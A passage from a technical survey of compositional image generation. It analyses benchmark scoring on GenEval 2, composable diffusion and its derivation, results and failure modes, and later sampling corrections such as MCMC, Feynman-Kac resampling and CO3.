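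### Why 84.3 is not comparable with 35.8%

The 84.3, published in October 2026, is a Soft-TIFA score, the automatic measure that comes with GenEval 2. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, answers one question about each atom, and the method records the probability pᵢ that it assigns to the correct answer. The whole-prompt score for an image with *n* atoms is the geometric mean

GM = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n),

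and the benchmark score is the average over all prompts, multiplied by 100. Kamath and colleagues found that this measure ranks a correct image above an incorrect one about 94% of the time. It is therefore good for ranking images, but it is not the percentage of correct images.

Suppose an image satisfies nine of ten atoms, each with a probability of 0.99, and clearly fails the tenth, with a probability of 0.01. The product of these probabilities is about 0.009, but the benchmark averages its tenth root, 0.63, across images. This image therefore counts as 63 points, while a human annotator would count it as a failure and give it zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 on this measure and 31.0% with human annotators, and Qwen-Image scored 33.8 and 26.8%.

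GenRevisit also checks its images with the same version of Qwen3-VL and the same formula as the benchmark, then submits the highest-scoring image. If the scorer mistakenly favours an image, that image is therefore more likely to be selected. The planner was also trained with rewards based on the same judgments. EPIC relies mainly on other tools for its checks, so its score of 71.5 is less exposed to this problem.

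Much of the improvement is probably still real. GenRevisit also raised Qwen-Image-2512 from 74.0 to 98.4 on the original GenEval, which has its own detector-based scoring. But without human ratings of the final images, nobody can convert the score of 84.3 into a share of prompts rendered correctly.

The separate scores for actions are not comparable either. GenRevisit scored 53.9 on actions, and its results table lists 86.7 for Nano Banana, but the 86.7 comes from human annotators. Qwen3-VL scores actions much lower than people do, averaging 31.4 across four models compared with 65.0 from people.

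### Teaching the generator to check itself

Loops work because checking an image is easier than drawing it. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (Park and Han, 2026) studied models that both interpret and generate images. As the number of atoms rose from three to ten, the models' ability to answer questions about correct images stayed fairly stable, while their generation scores fell almost to zero. The two tasks are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that these models can recognise combinations they cannot draw.

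Park and Han used the model's own attention to locate each phrase in a training image, then trained the generator to match the content at each location. This raised the Soft-TIFA score of the 4-billion-parameter BLIP-3o from 11.8 to 16.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images reached 13.0.

*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses criticism of images to train the generator. A vision-language model lists what is wrong with an image and writes a corrected prompt. Given the original prompt, the generator then learns to match the denoising predictions that a copy of itself makes from the corrected one. With an outside critic, Qwen-Image-2512 improved only from 33.0 to 35.5. Qwen-Image-2.1 rose from a surprisingly low 13.3 to 40.4, and to 50.3 with one round of criticism during generation. Training can thus provide some of the benefit of criticism during generation, but that criticism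 still helps after training.

### Whether scaling can close the gap

In the AAAI survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue that neither larger models nor current remedies can solve the problem. They measure interference with ρ, the success rate for all requirements together divided by the product of the success rates for each alone. In their example, a model succeeds 70% of the time at each of counting, positioning and leaving something out. If the three were independent, it would succeed at all of them together 34% of the time, but with ρ = 0.58, an illustrative value rather than a measured one, the rate is about 20%.

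On GenEval 2, Gemini's observed rate without rewriting is 0.87 times the expected rate over all prompt lengths and 0.56 times for prompts with seven to ten atoms. This comparison is rough because ρ strictly requires rates measured separately, but Vatsa and colleagues seem to be right that long prompts cause serious interference.

Their claim that the gap will persist is much weaker. They cite scaling evidence from the DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 papers, published in 2023 and 2024. On Soft-TIFA, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 5.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5-large 22.8 and the first Nano Banana 44.6. Wang and colleagues list Nano Banana 2 at 63.4 for a single image. Successive models have kept improving, but they differ in their text encoders and training data as well as in size, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of size. EPIC also more than doubled its generator's score without changing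 any weights.

Vatsa and colleagues also point out that satisfying many spatial constraints at once is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. This matters little for a prompt with three kinds of object, because a workable layout is easy to find. Their argument from training data is stronger. Words such as "no" and "without" appear in only about 0.4% of captions in COCO and 0.6% in LAION-400M, a large web dataset. GenEval 2 has no prompts that ask for something to be absent, so better scores on it don't show that models have improved at following such requests.

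The newest closed models still fail most of the hardest prompts. On the stricter measure of *GenOlympiad*, the first Nano Banana scored 5.5, Nano Banana 2 scored 12.4, and Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9. GPT-Image-2.5 beat all three only when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its prompts.

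## Composable diffusion: adding the predictions for separate phrases

The models discussed so far process the whole prompt at once, and most remedies are meant to keep its phrases apart inside the network. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) separated the phrases completely, making one noise prediction for each phrase and adding the predictions together. They argued that a text encoding of fixed size cannot hold an arbitrarily complex description. The method needs no extra training, because any model built for classifier-free guidance can predict noise both with and without a condition.

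### Deriving the rule

Let *x* be an image and c₁, …, cₙ the conditions, such as "a red cube" and "a blue sphere". Bayes' rule gives

p(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) · p(c₁, …, cₙ | x),

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that does not depend on *x*". The last term involves all the conditions at once, and a model that has only seen them separately cannot supply it. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the conditions are independent given the image:

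p(c₁, …, cₙ | x) = p(c₁ | x) · … · p(cₙ | x).

Under this assumption, once the image is known, learning that one condition applies gives no further information about another. The conditions may still be correlated across images. Yang and Fukumizu (2026), in *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance*, give the example of two chemical properties that tend to occur together. A molecule's structure can determine both, so once the structure is known, neither property adds information about the other.

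Applying Bayes' rule to each factor gives p(cᵢ | x) ∝ p(x | cᵢ) / p(x), and therefore

p(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) · Πᵢ [ p(x | cᵢ) / p(x) ].

Each ratio measures how much more common the image is under one condition than in general. The earlier paper *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models* (Du, Li and Mordatch, 2020) multiplied the distributions p(x | cᵢ) without dividing by p(x). This counts an image's general plausibility once for every condition, so each added condition favors typical images more.

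Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the product into a sum of scores. Predicted noise is proportional to the score, so the same sum applies to the network's predictions for a noisy image *z*:

ε̂(z) = ε(z) + Σᵢ wᵢ [ ε(z, cᵢ) − ε(z) ].

When every weight wᵢ is 1, this formula is the rule just derived, apart from a sampling error. The error arises because conditions that are independent given the clean image may not be independent given a noisy one. Larger weights strengthen the influence of the conditions. With a single condition, the formula reduces to classifier-free guidance.

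### The sampling loop

For "a red cube" and "a blue sphere", the sampler starts from pure noise and runs the same network three times at each step: with a blank prompt, with "a red cube" and with "a blue sphere". All three runs receive the same noisy image. Suppose that at one point in the image they predict noise of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. With both weights at 2, the combined prediction is

0.2 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) + 2 × (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.6.

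The sampler subtracts the combined prediction, adds a little fresh noise and moves on to the next step. With *n* phrases, each step takes *n* + 1 runs of the model.

If the phrase "a blue sphere" makes no difference at some point in the image, its run gives the same value there as the blank prompt, and its term is zero. Ideally, the cube's phrase would control one part of the image and the sphere's phrase another. But the network never processes both phrases together, so they can influence each other only through the noisy image they share. That image has to develop a cube in one place and a sphere in another before each phrase can control its own region.

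### Negation

To draw *c* without *d*, Liu and colleagues divide by the unwanted condition's probability instead of multiplying by it:

p(x | c, not d) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x) / p(d | x).

The combined prediction becomes ε(z) + w [ε(z, c) − ε(z, d)]. This is an approximation because it uses 1 / p(d | x) in place of 1 − p(d | x), the probability that *d* does not apply. Suppose *d* has a probability of 0.1 for one image and 0.001 for another. Both images are very likely free of *d* (90% and 99.9%), but the formula weights the second 100 times as heavily as the first.

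Du and colleagues point out that negation needs to be paired with a positive condition, since "not red" alone allows chaotic textures as well as blue objects. In their test on simple rendered scenes, a model given only a position produced a particular colour 20.1% of the time. Negating that colour reduced the rate to 9.6%.

### The 2022 results

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on three sets of labelled images. The first contained CLEVR images, which are computer renderings, showing one to five simple objects, with each image labelled with the coordinates of one object. The second contained CLEVR scenes labelled with one relation between two objects, such as "a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder". The third contained photographs of faces labelled for smiling, glasses and gender. The model learned from one label at a time and then generated images to match up to three labels together.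 Classifiers trained on real images from each domain checked 5,000 generated images per test.

The table compares the share of images that met every condition with the product of the single-condition rates, which Liu and colleagues do not calculate:

| Task | One condition | Two conditions | Two, expected if independent | Three conditions | Three, expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
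| Object positions | 86.4% | 59.2% | 74.7% | 31.4% | 64.5% |
| Relations | 60.4% | 21.8% | 36.5% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| Faces | 99.3% | 92.7% | 98.5% | 68.9% | 97.8% |

With three conditions, accuracy is far below the product of the single-condition accuracies in every case. It is about half the product for object positions and about an eighth for relations. On faces, the model almost never failed a single condition, but nearly a third of the images missed at least one of three.

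The paper emphasises the comparison with other methods. For three positions, adding diffusion predictions was 24.02 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative, the energy-based approach of Du and colleagues, which scored 7.3%. For three relations, an energy-based model was slightly more accurate, at 4.3%, but its images looked much less like the real ones. On faces, LACE, which uses classifiers to steer a different kind of image generator, satisfied all three attributes 80.9% of the time, but its images were also less realistic.

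None of these baselines was a diffusion model trained on several positions at once. The closest was OpenAI's GLIDE, whose code Liu and colleagues used to train a model for each task. It placed a single object correctly in only 0.86% of images, so it had not learned to use the coordinates. The results therefore show that adding predictions beat the other methods of 2022, but they don't show that it beats a model that learns the conditions jointly.

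Liu and colleagues also don't measure performance on scenes with more objects than the training images. A test with three positions requires three objects, and the training images had up to five. They do show pictures with more than five objects in the requested places, a striking result given the training data, but they report no success rate for these pictures.

For text prompts, the evidence consists only of example pictures. Liu and colleagues split descriptions into phrases and gave them to the released version of GLIDE. GLIDE left out the bungalows when given "A pink sky in the horizon, a sailboat at the sea, and overwater bungalows" as one sentence, but included them when given three separate phrases. In another case, "a bear in a red forest" produced a red bear. In some combinations the objects merged completely, producing an object with the shape of a bird and the colours of a flower,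 and a sofa with a dog's fur. Merging usually happened when both objects were in the centre of the image.

### Later comparisons

The method has done poorly on text prompts since then. *T2I-CompBench++* (2023), a benchmark of prompts about attributes, positions, counts and relations, applied it to Stable Diffusion 2. It lowered the score in all eight categories, including those for colours, where prompts such as "a green bench and a red car" are easy to split. These are the automatic scores for five of the categories:

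| Category | Stable Diffusion 2 | With added predictions | With Attend-and-Excite | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Shape | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Texture | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Position in the image | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Number of objects | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

Human ratings also fell in every category, including from 0.77 to 0.62 out of 1 for colour. The ratings cover only 50 images per category, but the drops for colour, shape and texture are large and agree with the automatic scores. Stable Diffusion 3, which processes the whole prompt at once, does far better than either version of the older model.

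In the user study by Chefer and colleagues, composable diffusion received none of the votes for prompts with two animals and 1.7% for prompts with an animal and a coloured object, less than unmodified Stable Diffusion in both cases. For two coloured objects it received 9.8%, compared with 5.7% for Stable Diffusion, which suggests the method may still help with such prompts. Each group had only ten prompts, so this difference could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if separate phrases reduce colour leakage.

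Yu and Gao (2025), in *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores*, returned to the CLEVR model that Liu and colleagues had trained and checked object positions with a newer segmentation model. Accuracy again fell steeply as they added positions, up to five. Yu and Gao then used the model to check its own images. For each condition, they added noise to the finished image and measured

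lift(x | c) ≈ E[ ‖ε − ε(z)‖² − ‖ε − ε(z, c)‖² ],

where ε is the added noise. A positive value means that knowing the condition helps the network predict the noise, as it should if the condition is true of the image. Rejecting images with a negative value for any condition kept accuracy fairly stable as the number of positions grew. The network could thus often recognise that a condition was unmet in an image its own combined predictions had produced. Fixed weights push the image towards each condition, but they do not guarantee that it satisfies all of them.

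The most direct comparison uses one network in both ways. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, trained diffusion models on handwritten digits in ten colours. They then requested each combination either by giving the network the digit and colour together or by adding its separate predictions for the two:

| Combinations in training | Digit and colour given together | Separate predictions added |
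|---|---|---|
| All, equally common | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| All, some more common than others | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Only some (tested on the missing ones) | 33.14% | 7.40% |

A clean image of a digit shows both its shape and its colour, so the independence assumption holds for it no matter how uneven the training data is. The drop in the second row must therefore come from the noisy steps or from the network's imperfect predictions. At a noisy step, both the digit and its colour may be unclear. If most fours in the training data were green, evidence for a four is also evidence for green at that step, so the separate prediction for "four" shifts the image towards green even when the user asked for pink.

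Adding predictions can work better than giving both attributes together when the combination is missing from the training data. When Gaudi and colleagues trained on celebrity photographs with no smiling men, giving both attributes together produced a smiling man in 2.5% of images, while adding the predictions produced one in 10.6%. Both rates are low, and the images made by adding predictions were less realistic.

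Their remedy, CoInD, trains the network to obey the rule. It adds a penalty

‖ ε(z, a, b) − ε(z, a) − ε(z, b) + ε(z) ‖²,

which is zero when the prediction for both conditions together equals the combination of the separate ones. With this penalty, adding predictions succeeded for 99.95% of the digits when some combinations were more common than others, and for 52.4% of the missing combinations, up from 7.4%. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the network had learned its conditions, and training could reduce it.

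### What "a cat" implies about dogs

The rule can give the wrong pictures even when every prediction is perfect. Suppose that 45% of the training images show only a cat, 45% only a dog, 1% both and 9% neither. The caption "a cat" fits a cat-only image with probability 1, an image of both animals with probability *q*, and a dog-only image with probability 0.02, to allow for a few mislabelled pictures. The caption "a dog" works the same way with the animals exchanged, and neither caption fits the images with no cat or dog.

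The rule multiplies each kind of image's share of the training data by the probabilities of the two captions:

| Image | Share | "A cat" | "A dog" | Product if q = 1 | Product if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat only | 0.45 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| Dog only | 0.45 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| Both | 0.01 | q | q | 0.0100 | 0.0009 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If *q* is 1, images of both animals make up 0.0100 / 0.0280 = 36% of the result. If *q* is 0.3, they make up only 0.0009 / 0.0189 = 5%, and the other 95% show a single animal even though the request was for two.

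Raising both weights to 3 cubes the caption probabilities but does not change the shares they are multiplied by. Images of both animals then have a product of 0.01 × *q*⁶, and the two single-animal kinds have 0.45 × 0.02³ each. The share of images showing both animals rises to over 99% if *q* is 1 and to about 50% if *q* is 0.3. Higher weights help in both cases because *q*² is greater than 0.02, so the product of the two caption probabilities is higher for an image of both animals than for an image of one. If *q* were 0.1, the same change would reduce the share from 0.6% to 0.1%.

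A low *q* is realistic. Someone who photographs a cat next to a dog will usually mention both, so the caption "a cat" often implies that there is no dog. The rule correctly finds images that two people, captioning independently, might label "a cat" and "a dog", but many of those are mislabelled pictures of one animal. A user who types both phrases wants an image that contains both animals. The two goals match only if leaving something out of a caption doesn't imply that it is absent from the image.

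The CLEVR position labels come much closer to this. Each label gave the position of one object in a scene that could contain four others, so it did not imply that the others were absent. A scene with two objects might receive either object's label with probability one half, which makes *q* only 0.5, but the labels were computer-generated and essentially never wrong. If the 0.02 in the cat and dog example were zero, any positive *q* would put 100% of the probability on images of both animals.

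In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025), Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues tested both kinds of label on CLEVR scenes. In one experiment, every training image contained exactly one object, so the label "object at the lower left" also meant "nothing anywhere else". An image with two objects had zero probability under each condition, and therefore under the rule. When Bradley and colleagues combined several positions, the model usually failed to draw the requested objects and often drew none. In another experiment, each training scene had up to four additional objects in random places. The same rule then worked for more objects than the five in the largest training scenes, although flaws appeared when the number became large.

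So the same formula and request can produce different results, depending on what else was true of the training images labeled with each condition. This is hard to control for text prompts, because web captions were written to describe whole pictures, not to be combined.

### Which errors the method avoids and which it creates

Encoding the phrases separately removes one source of leakage. If CLIP encodes "a green bag" and "a red apple" separately, its vector for "apple" can't be affected by "green". The phrases also don't compete for attention, because "bag" and "apple" are never in the same softmax. A picture with the colours swapped, showing a red bag and a green apple, fits neither phrase, so both predictions push away from it.

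This protection works only between phrases. The red bear appeared because "bear" and "red forest" were in the same phrase, where the encoder and attention layers could still apply "red" to the bear. Splitting the phrase further would separate the forest from its colour, or the bear from the forest.

Hybrids are the main new error. Chefer and colleagues found that with "a cat and a dog", the method tended to put a dog's face on a cat's body or the reverse, and that "a frog and a pink bench" could produce a frog in the shape of a bench. The cat and dog example suggests why. Suppose a hybrid fits each caption with probability 0.4. The product is 0.16, compared with 0.02 for a picture of a cat alone and 0.09 for a picture of two separate animals if *q* is 0.3. Only the factor p(x), which is tiny for hybrids, makes them unlikely. Higher weights help against omission, but they can also encourage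 merging because they strengthen the captions relative to p(x). At weights of 3, the product for the hybrid is 512 times the product for the lone cat, instead of 8 times.

Automatic scores can hide this error. Chefer and colleagues note that a car shaped like a bird can score well on CLIP for both "a bird" and "a car". On some groups of prompts, Composable Diffusion had the second-best CLIP image scores, behind Attend-and-Excite. When the researchers instead had a model caption each image and compared the caption with the prompt, Composable Diffusion came last in every group. The gap was widest for prompts with two animals, where it scored 0.692 compared with 0.767 for plain Stable Diffusion.

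The other new error is the loss of relations between phrases. If "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" is split into "a red cube" and "a blue sphere", neither prediction depends on which object is on top. Liu and colleagues avoid this in their examples by repeating a noun, as in "A church", "A forest behind the church" and "A parking lot next to the church". But this puts two objects back into one phrase, where their attributes can mix, and nothing in the rule ensures that the three phrases describe the same church. One of their CLEVR examples combines a phrase for a small brown sphere below a green one with a phrase for a small brown sphere behind a gray cube, and a scene with two brown spheres would satisfy both. In *T2I-CompBench++*, human ratings of Stable Diffusion 2 for actions and similar relations, its easiest category without added predictions, fell from 0.98 to 0.81 with them.

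## When adding predictions gives the right images, and when it cannot

Even when every prediction is perfect, composable diffusion usually fails to sample from the intended product distribution, because the sum of the predictions is correct for clean images but not for noisy ones.

### Why the sum is wrong at intermediate noise levels

Let p₁ and p₂ be the image distributions for two conditions, and suppose the target is proportional to p₁ × p₂. To sample from the target, a diffusion model needs its score after noise has blurred it. Adding the scores for the two conditions instead gives the score of the distribution that results from blurring p₁ and p₂ separately and then multiplying them. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the order of blurring and multiplying matters at every noise level above zero.

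Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, worked out the size of the error for Gaussian distributions. Suppose each "image" is a single number, p₁ is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 0.1, and p₂ is one with variance 10. Both have a weight of one half, so the target is proportional to p₁^½ × p₂^½. Multiplying Gaussians adds their precisions (one divided by the variance), which gives

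1 / variance = ½ · (1 / 0.1) + ½ · (1 / 10) = 5.05,

or a variance of about 0.2. The deterministic sampler with added scores multiplies the variances instead and produces 0.1^½ × 10^½ = 1, which is five times too large. With variances of 0.01 and 100, the true value would be 0.02 and the sampler would still give 1, so the error has no upper limit.

A single noise level shows where the error comes from. Take the point at which the sampler has scaled the variance of the data down by half and added noise of variance 0.5. The noisy versions of p₁ and p₂ then have variances of 0.55 and 5.5, and the noisy target has a variance of 0.6. Averaging the two scores gives the score of a Gaussian with variance

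1 / (½ / 0.55 + ½ / 5.5) = 1.

The score of a centred Gaussian at *x* is −x divided by its variance, so the averaged score pulls each sample towards the centre with only 60% of the correct strength. The averaged score becomes correct as the noise disappears, but by then too little denoising remains to move the samples close enough to the centre.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, prove that for any number of centred Gaussians of this kind, blurring and multiplying give the same result in either order only if all the variances are equal. They note that classifier-free guidance has the same flaw, because it also adds scores at every noise level. Guidance closely approximates its stated target but doesn't sample from it exactly.

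### Conditions that change separate parts of an image

The order makes no difference for some sets of conditions, and Bradley and colleagues worked out which ones. They first had to define a correct result. It can't be defined as the product of the distributions, because if every training image had one object, the product rules out images with two, even when the user wants two.

They therefore have the user specify which aspect of the image each condition should control. A distribution is a *projective composition* if each aspect, viewed on its own, varies as it does under its own condition. In symbols, if Πᵢ extracts aspect *i*, then Πᵢ(*x*) has the same distribution whether *x* comes from the composition or from pᵢ. For objects at two positions, the aspects are the pixels around each position. The definition does not specify how the aspects vary together, so more than one distribution can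 satisfy it.

Adding predictions achieves this for *factorized conditionals*, a set of distributions in which each condition changes its own separate part of the image and leaves the rest alone. More exactly, there is a background distribution p_b and a division of the pixels into separate sets M_b, M₁, …, M_k. The sets are independent of each other under p_b, and each condition satisfies

pᵢ(x) = pᵢ(x on Mᵢ) · p_b(x everywhere else).

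An image for condition *i* is thus a background image with the region Mᵢ repainted. In the product p_b · Πᵢ (pᵢ / p_b), everything outside Mᵢ cancels from each ratio, which leaves

p̂(x) = p_b(x on M_b) · p₁(x on M₁) · … · p_k(x on M_k).

Bradley and colleagues prove that this is a projective composition and that an ordinary diffusion sampler with added scores draws from it exactly. The proof works because diffusion adds independent noise to each pixel, so the regions stay independent as the noise grows. Adding noise to the distributions before multiplying them therefore gives the same result as adding it afterwards.

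Their CLEVR scenes with a single object come close to this case when p_b is the distribution of empty scenes. With that background, adding the predictions produced images with several objects in the right places, but it worked less well as the number of objects approached nine. Objects cast shadows and can hide one another, so their regions are not fully independent, and these effects add up as the number of objects grows.

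The same conditions failed when the background p_b was the distribution of all the one-object images, because an object in one region of those images implies that the other regions are empty, so the regions aren't independent. A text-to-image model's blank prompt also represents all its training images, but it may still work tolerably as a background because photographs usually contain many things, and one more object implies little about the rest.

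Many conditions don't correspond to a fixed region of the image. The style of an oil painting, for example, affects every pixel. Bradley and colleagues extend the theorem to such conditions. If some smooth, reversible transformation turns images into lists of features, and the conditions are factorized over those features, the same formula gives the correct composition, even if the transformation is unknown. Content and style are plausibly separate features, and when they combined a version of SDXL fine-tuned on photographs of one dog with a condition for oil paintings, they got oil paintings of that dog. Adding the predictions for "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse", which both control the subject, gave a strange result, while "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat".

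The extended theorem, however, guarantees only that the formula describes the right distribution, not that a diffusion sampler reaches it. Sampling is guaranteed to work only for transformations that rotate or reflect the space of images, because these leave the distribution of Gaussian noise unchanged.

In an experiment with colours, the sampler could combine yellow objects with blue, cyan or magenta ones, but not with brown, gray, green or red ones. Yellow objects differed from the gray background mainly in the blue channel, where blue, cyan and magenta objects matched it, so the two colours in each of those pairs differed from the background in separate channels. A suitable transformation still exists for the other pairs, so the target was correct and only the sampling failed, even with more sophisticated samplers. Bradley and colleagues suggest that a composed distribution can change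 abruptly as the noise falls, even when each of its parts changes smoothly.

### Letting the image settle at each noise level

Du and colleagues keep the added scores but change how the sampler uses them. The sum is the exact score of the product of the noisy distributions, though not of the noisy target. As the noise falls, these products change from a plain Gaussian into the target. A sampler that drew correctly from each product in turn would therefore end with samples from the target. Ordinary denoising doesn't do this, because each step is correct only if the next distribution is the current one with slightly less noise, and the products aren't related in that way.

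Their solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a distribution by making many small random moves. The simplest version, Langevin dynamics, repeats

x ← x + (s² / 2) · (sum of scores at x) + s · ξ,

where *s* is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The scores pull *x* towards probable images, and the noise stops it from settling on a single peak. The sampler makes several such moves at one noise level before going on to the next. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo adds momentum, so each move goes further.

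A Metropolis correction cancels the error from finite step sizes by rejecting some moves. It requires the ratio of two images' probabilities, which an ordinary diffusion network doesn't provide. Du and colleagues therefore also trained energy networks, which output a log probability up to a constant and use its gradient as the score.

A two-dimensional test measured the average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product, where higher is better. The ordinary sampler scored −6.5. With the same kind of network, Langevin dynamics scored 1.8 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 2.4. An ordinary sampler with enough extra steps to match their computation reached only −2.9, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

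They also tested CLEVR scenes in which the training label gave the position of one object. The table shows the percentage of images with every requested cube in the right place, according to a trained classifier:

| Network and sampler | 1 cube | 2 cubes | 3 cubes | 4 cubes | 5 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, ordinary sampler | 70.8 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 64.1 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary network, Hamiltonian | 79.1 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
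| Energy network, ordinary sampler | 71.0 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 58.1 | 51.0 |
| Energy network, Hamiltonian with Metropolis | 91.6 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 76.5 | 72.7 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the sampler, not the model, causes compositions to fail. These figures support that only weakly. With one cube, the formula reduces to the ordinary conditional prediction, so there is no composition error to correct. Yet the best sampler improved the energy network by 20.6 points with one cube, almost as much as the 21.7 with five. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better sampling in general.

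The ordinary sampler also had no collapse in accuracy to repair. It got all five cubes right in 57.4% of images, compared with the 18% expected if each cube succeeded independently 70.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues, and later Yu and Gao, found a steep fall in accuracy on similar scenes. They used different models and different automatic checks, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

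MCMC can take five times as long as ordinary sampling, and energy networks double the memory and computation. For text prompts, Du and colleagues show example pictures but report no success rates.

### Weighting and copying candidates

Another way to correct the sampling error is to generate several images together and keep the ones that follow the right sequence of distributions. *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) introduced a method of this kind, which Soiffer and colleagues describe as follows:

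1. The sampler starts with K noisy images, called particles.
2. Each particle takes an ordinary denoising step with the added scores, including some fresh noise.
3. The method compares how the particles spread with how the product of the noisy distributions changes, and adjusts each particle's weight to make up the difference.
4. It then resamples the set, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low weights.

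With one particle there is nothing to choose from, and the method is the same as ordinary sampling.

The weights have a simple form when two conditions share a background. Let δ₁ be the score for one condition minus the score for the background, and let δ₂ be the same difference for the other condition. The general formula then reduces to a log weight that grows during denoising at the rate

η² δ₁ · δ₂,

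where η controls how much fresh noise each step adds. A particle gains weight where the two conditions push it in similar directions and loses weight where they push it in opposite ones. If each condition changes its own part of the image, δ₁ and δ₂ have no pixels in common and the product is zero. Soiffer and colleagues prove that the weights never change for factorized conditionals, as one would expect, since there is no sampling error to correct.

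In *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), Thornton, Béthune and colleagues used weighting and resampling with energy networks. Their method recovered a two-dimensional product that ordinary sampling got wrong. They also combined a model of men's faces with a model of faces wearing glasses. The combination works in the published sample, but some faces appear more than once because resampling makes copies. The particles can run in parallel, whereas MCMC moves must run one after another. Thornton and colleagues suggest adding MCMC moves after each resampling step to make the copies diverge.

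### Steering away from images of one object

MCMC and resampling are meant to sample more accurately from the product of the separate conditions. *Steer Away from Mode Collisions* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the model's prediction for the whole prompt and uses the separate phrases to specify what to avoid.

They suspect that omissions happen where two distributions overlap. A picture of a large cat with a barely visible dog in the background can be probable under both "a cat and a dog" and "a cat". Their method, CO3, therefore favours images that are probable under the whole prompt *C* but not under any single phrase cₖ, roughly according to

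p(x | C)² / Πₖ p(x | cₖ)^vₖ,

where the weights vₖ are positive and add up to one. In terms of noise predictions, this means 2ε(z, C) − Σₖ vₖ ε(z, cₖ). Composable diffusion adds the predictions for "a cat" and "a dog", whereas CO3 subtracts them.

CO3 adjusts the weights as the image forms. It measures the distance dₖ between the prediction for the whole prompt and the one for each phrase, and makes vₖ proportional to exp(−0.8 dₖ). If the image is turning into a picture of a cat alone, the prediction for "a cat" becomes the closest to the one for the whole prompt, and CO3 pushes away from it more strongly. CO3 makes these corrections in the first ten of 50 steps. In the first three, it uses weights that add up to zero, which replaces the noisy image with a mixture of predicted noises. This is in effect a search for a better starting point.

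Dutta and colleagues tested CO3 on SDXL with the prompts of Chefer and colleagues. ImageReward is a scoring model trained on human preferences, and the question-answering score runs from 0 to 1:

| Measure and prompts | SDXL | Composable diffusion | CO3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, two animals | 0.78 | −1.14 | 1.23 |
| ImageReward, animal and object | 1.56 | −0.21 | 1.67 |
| ImageReward, two coloured objects | 0.68 | −0.10 | 1.02 |
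| Question answering, two animals | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Question answering, animal and object | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Question answering, two coloured objects | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

CO3 beats composable diffusion by a wide margin, but it adds little to SDXL's question-answering score for coloured objects. This small gain is consistent with CO3's design, since its formula doesn't use separate information about which colour belongs to which object. The token merging method of Hu and colleagues, which ties each colour to its object, scored 0.64 on the same measure. In a human evaluation with 11 participants, CO3 raised the rating for complex everyday prompts from 0.60 to 0.80, but for complex prompts with rare concepts it scored 0.61 against SDXL's 0.63.

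Dutta and colleagues take the improvements as support for their overlap hypothesis. The support is partial, because the search for a better starting point alone raised the ImageReward score for two animals from 0.78 to 1.09. But the adaptive correction without that search reached 1.17, so steering away from single objects does seem to help. CO3 also depends on the model's prediction for the whole prompt. If the model has learned the combination badly, there may be no good images to steer towards, and Dutta and colleagues report that unrealistic prompts still fail.

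### When the target lies outside the training data

MCMC and Feynman–Kac correction assume that the learned scores are accurate wherever the sampler goes. Soiffer and colleagues tested what happens when the scores are inaccurate. They were motivated by biology, where researchers want to predict the combined effect of two drugs from experiments on each drug alone, but the same question applies to images.

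The total error is at most the sum of two errors. *Sampling error* is the distance between the sampler's output and the distribution that the learned scores imply. *Score error* is the distance between that distribution and the true target. Better samplers reduce only the sampling error.

The main experiment uses points in two dimensions. One condition gives a Gaussian with variance 10 on the horizontal axis and 1 on the vertical axis, and the other has the variances reversed. The composition is p₁ p₂ / p_b, so if the background has variance *b* on both axes, the target has variance

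1 / (1/10 + 1 − 1/b)

on both. Changing *b* alone therefore determines whether the conditions are factorized and whether the target lies inside the training data.

With b = 1, each condition widens only its own axis, so the conditions are factorized. But the target has variance 10 on both axes, so its typical points are far from the centre on both. About a third of the target's points are more than 3 units from the centre on the vertical axis, compared with 0.3% of the points from the condition that widens the horizontal axis. The network therefore has to predict scores in places where it had almost no training data.

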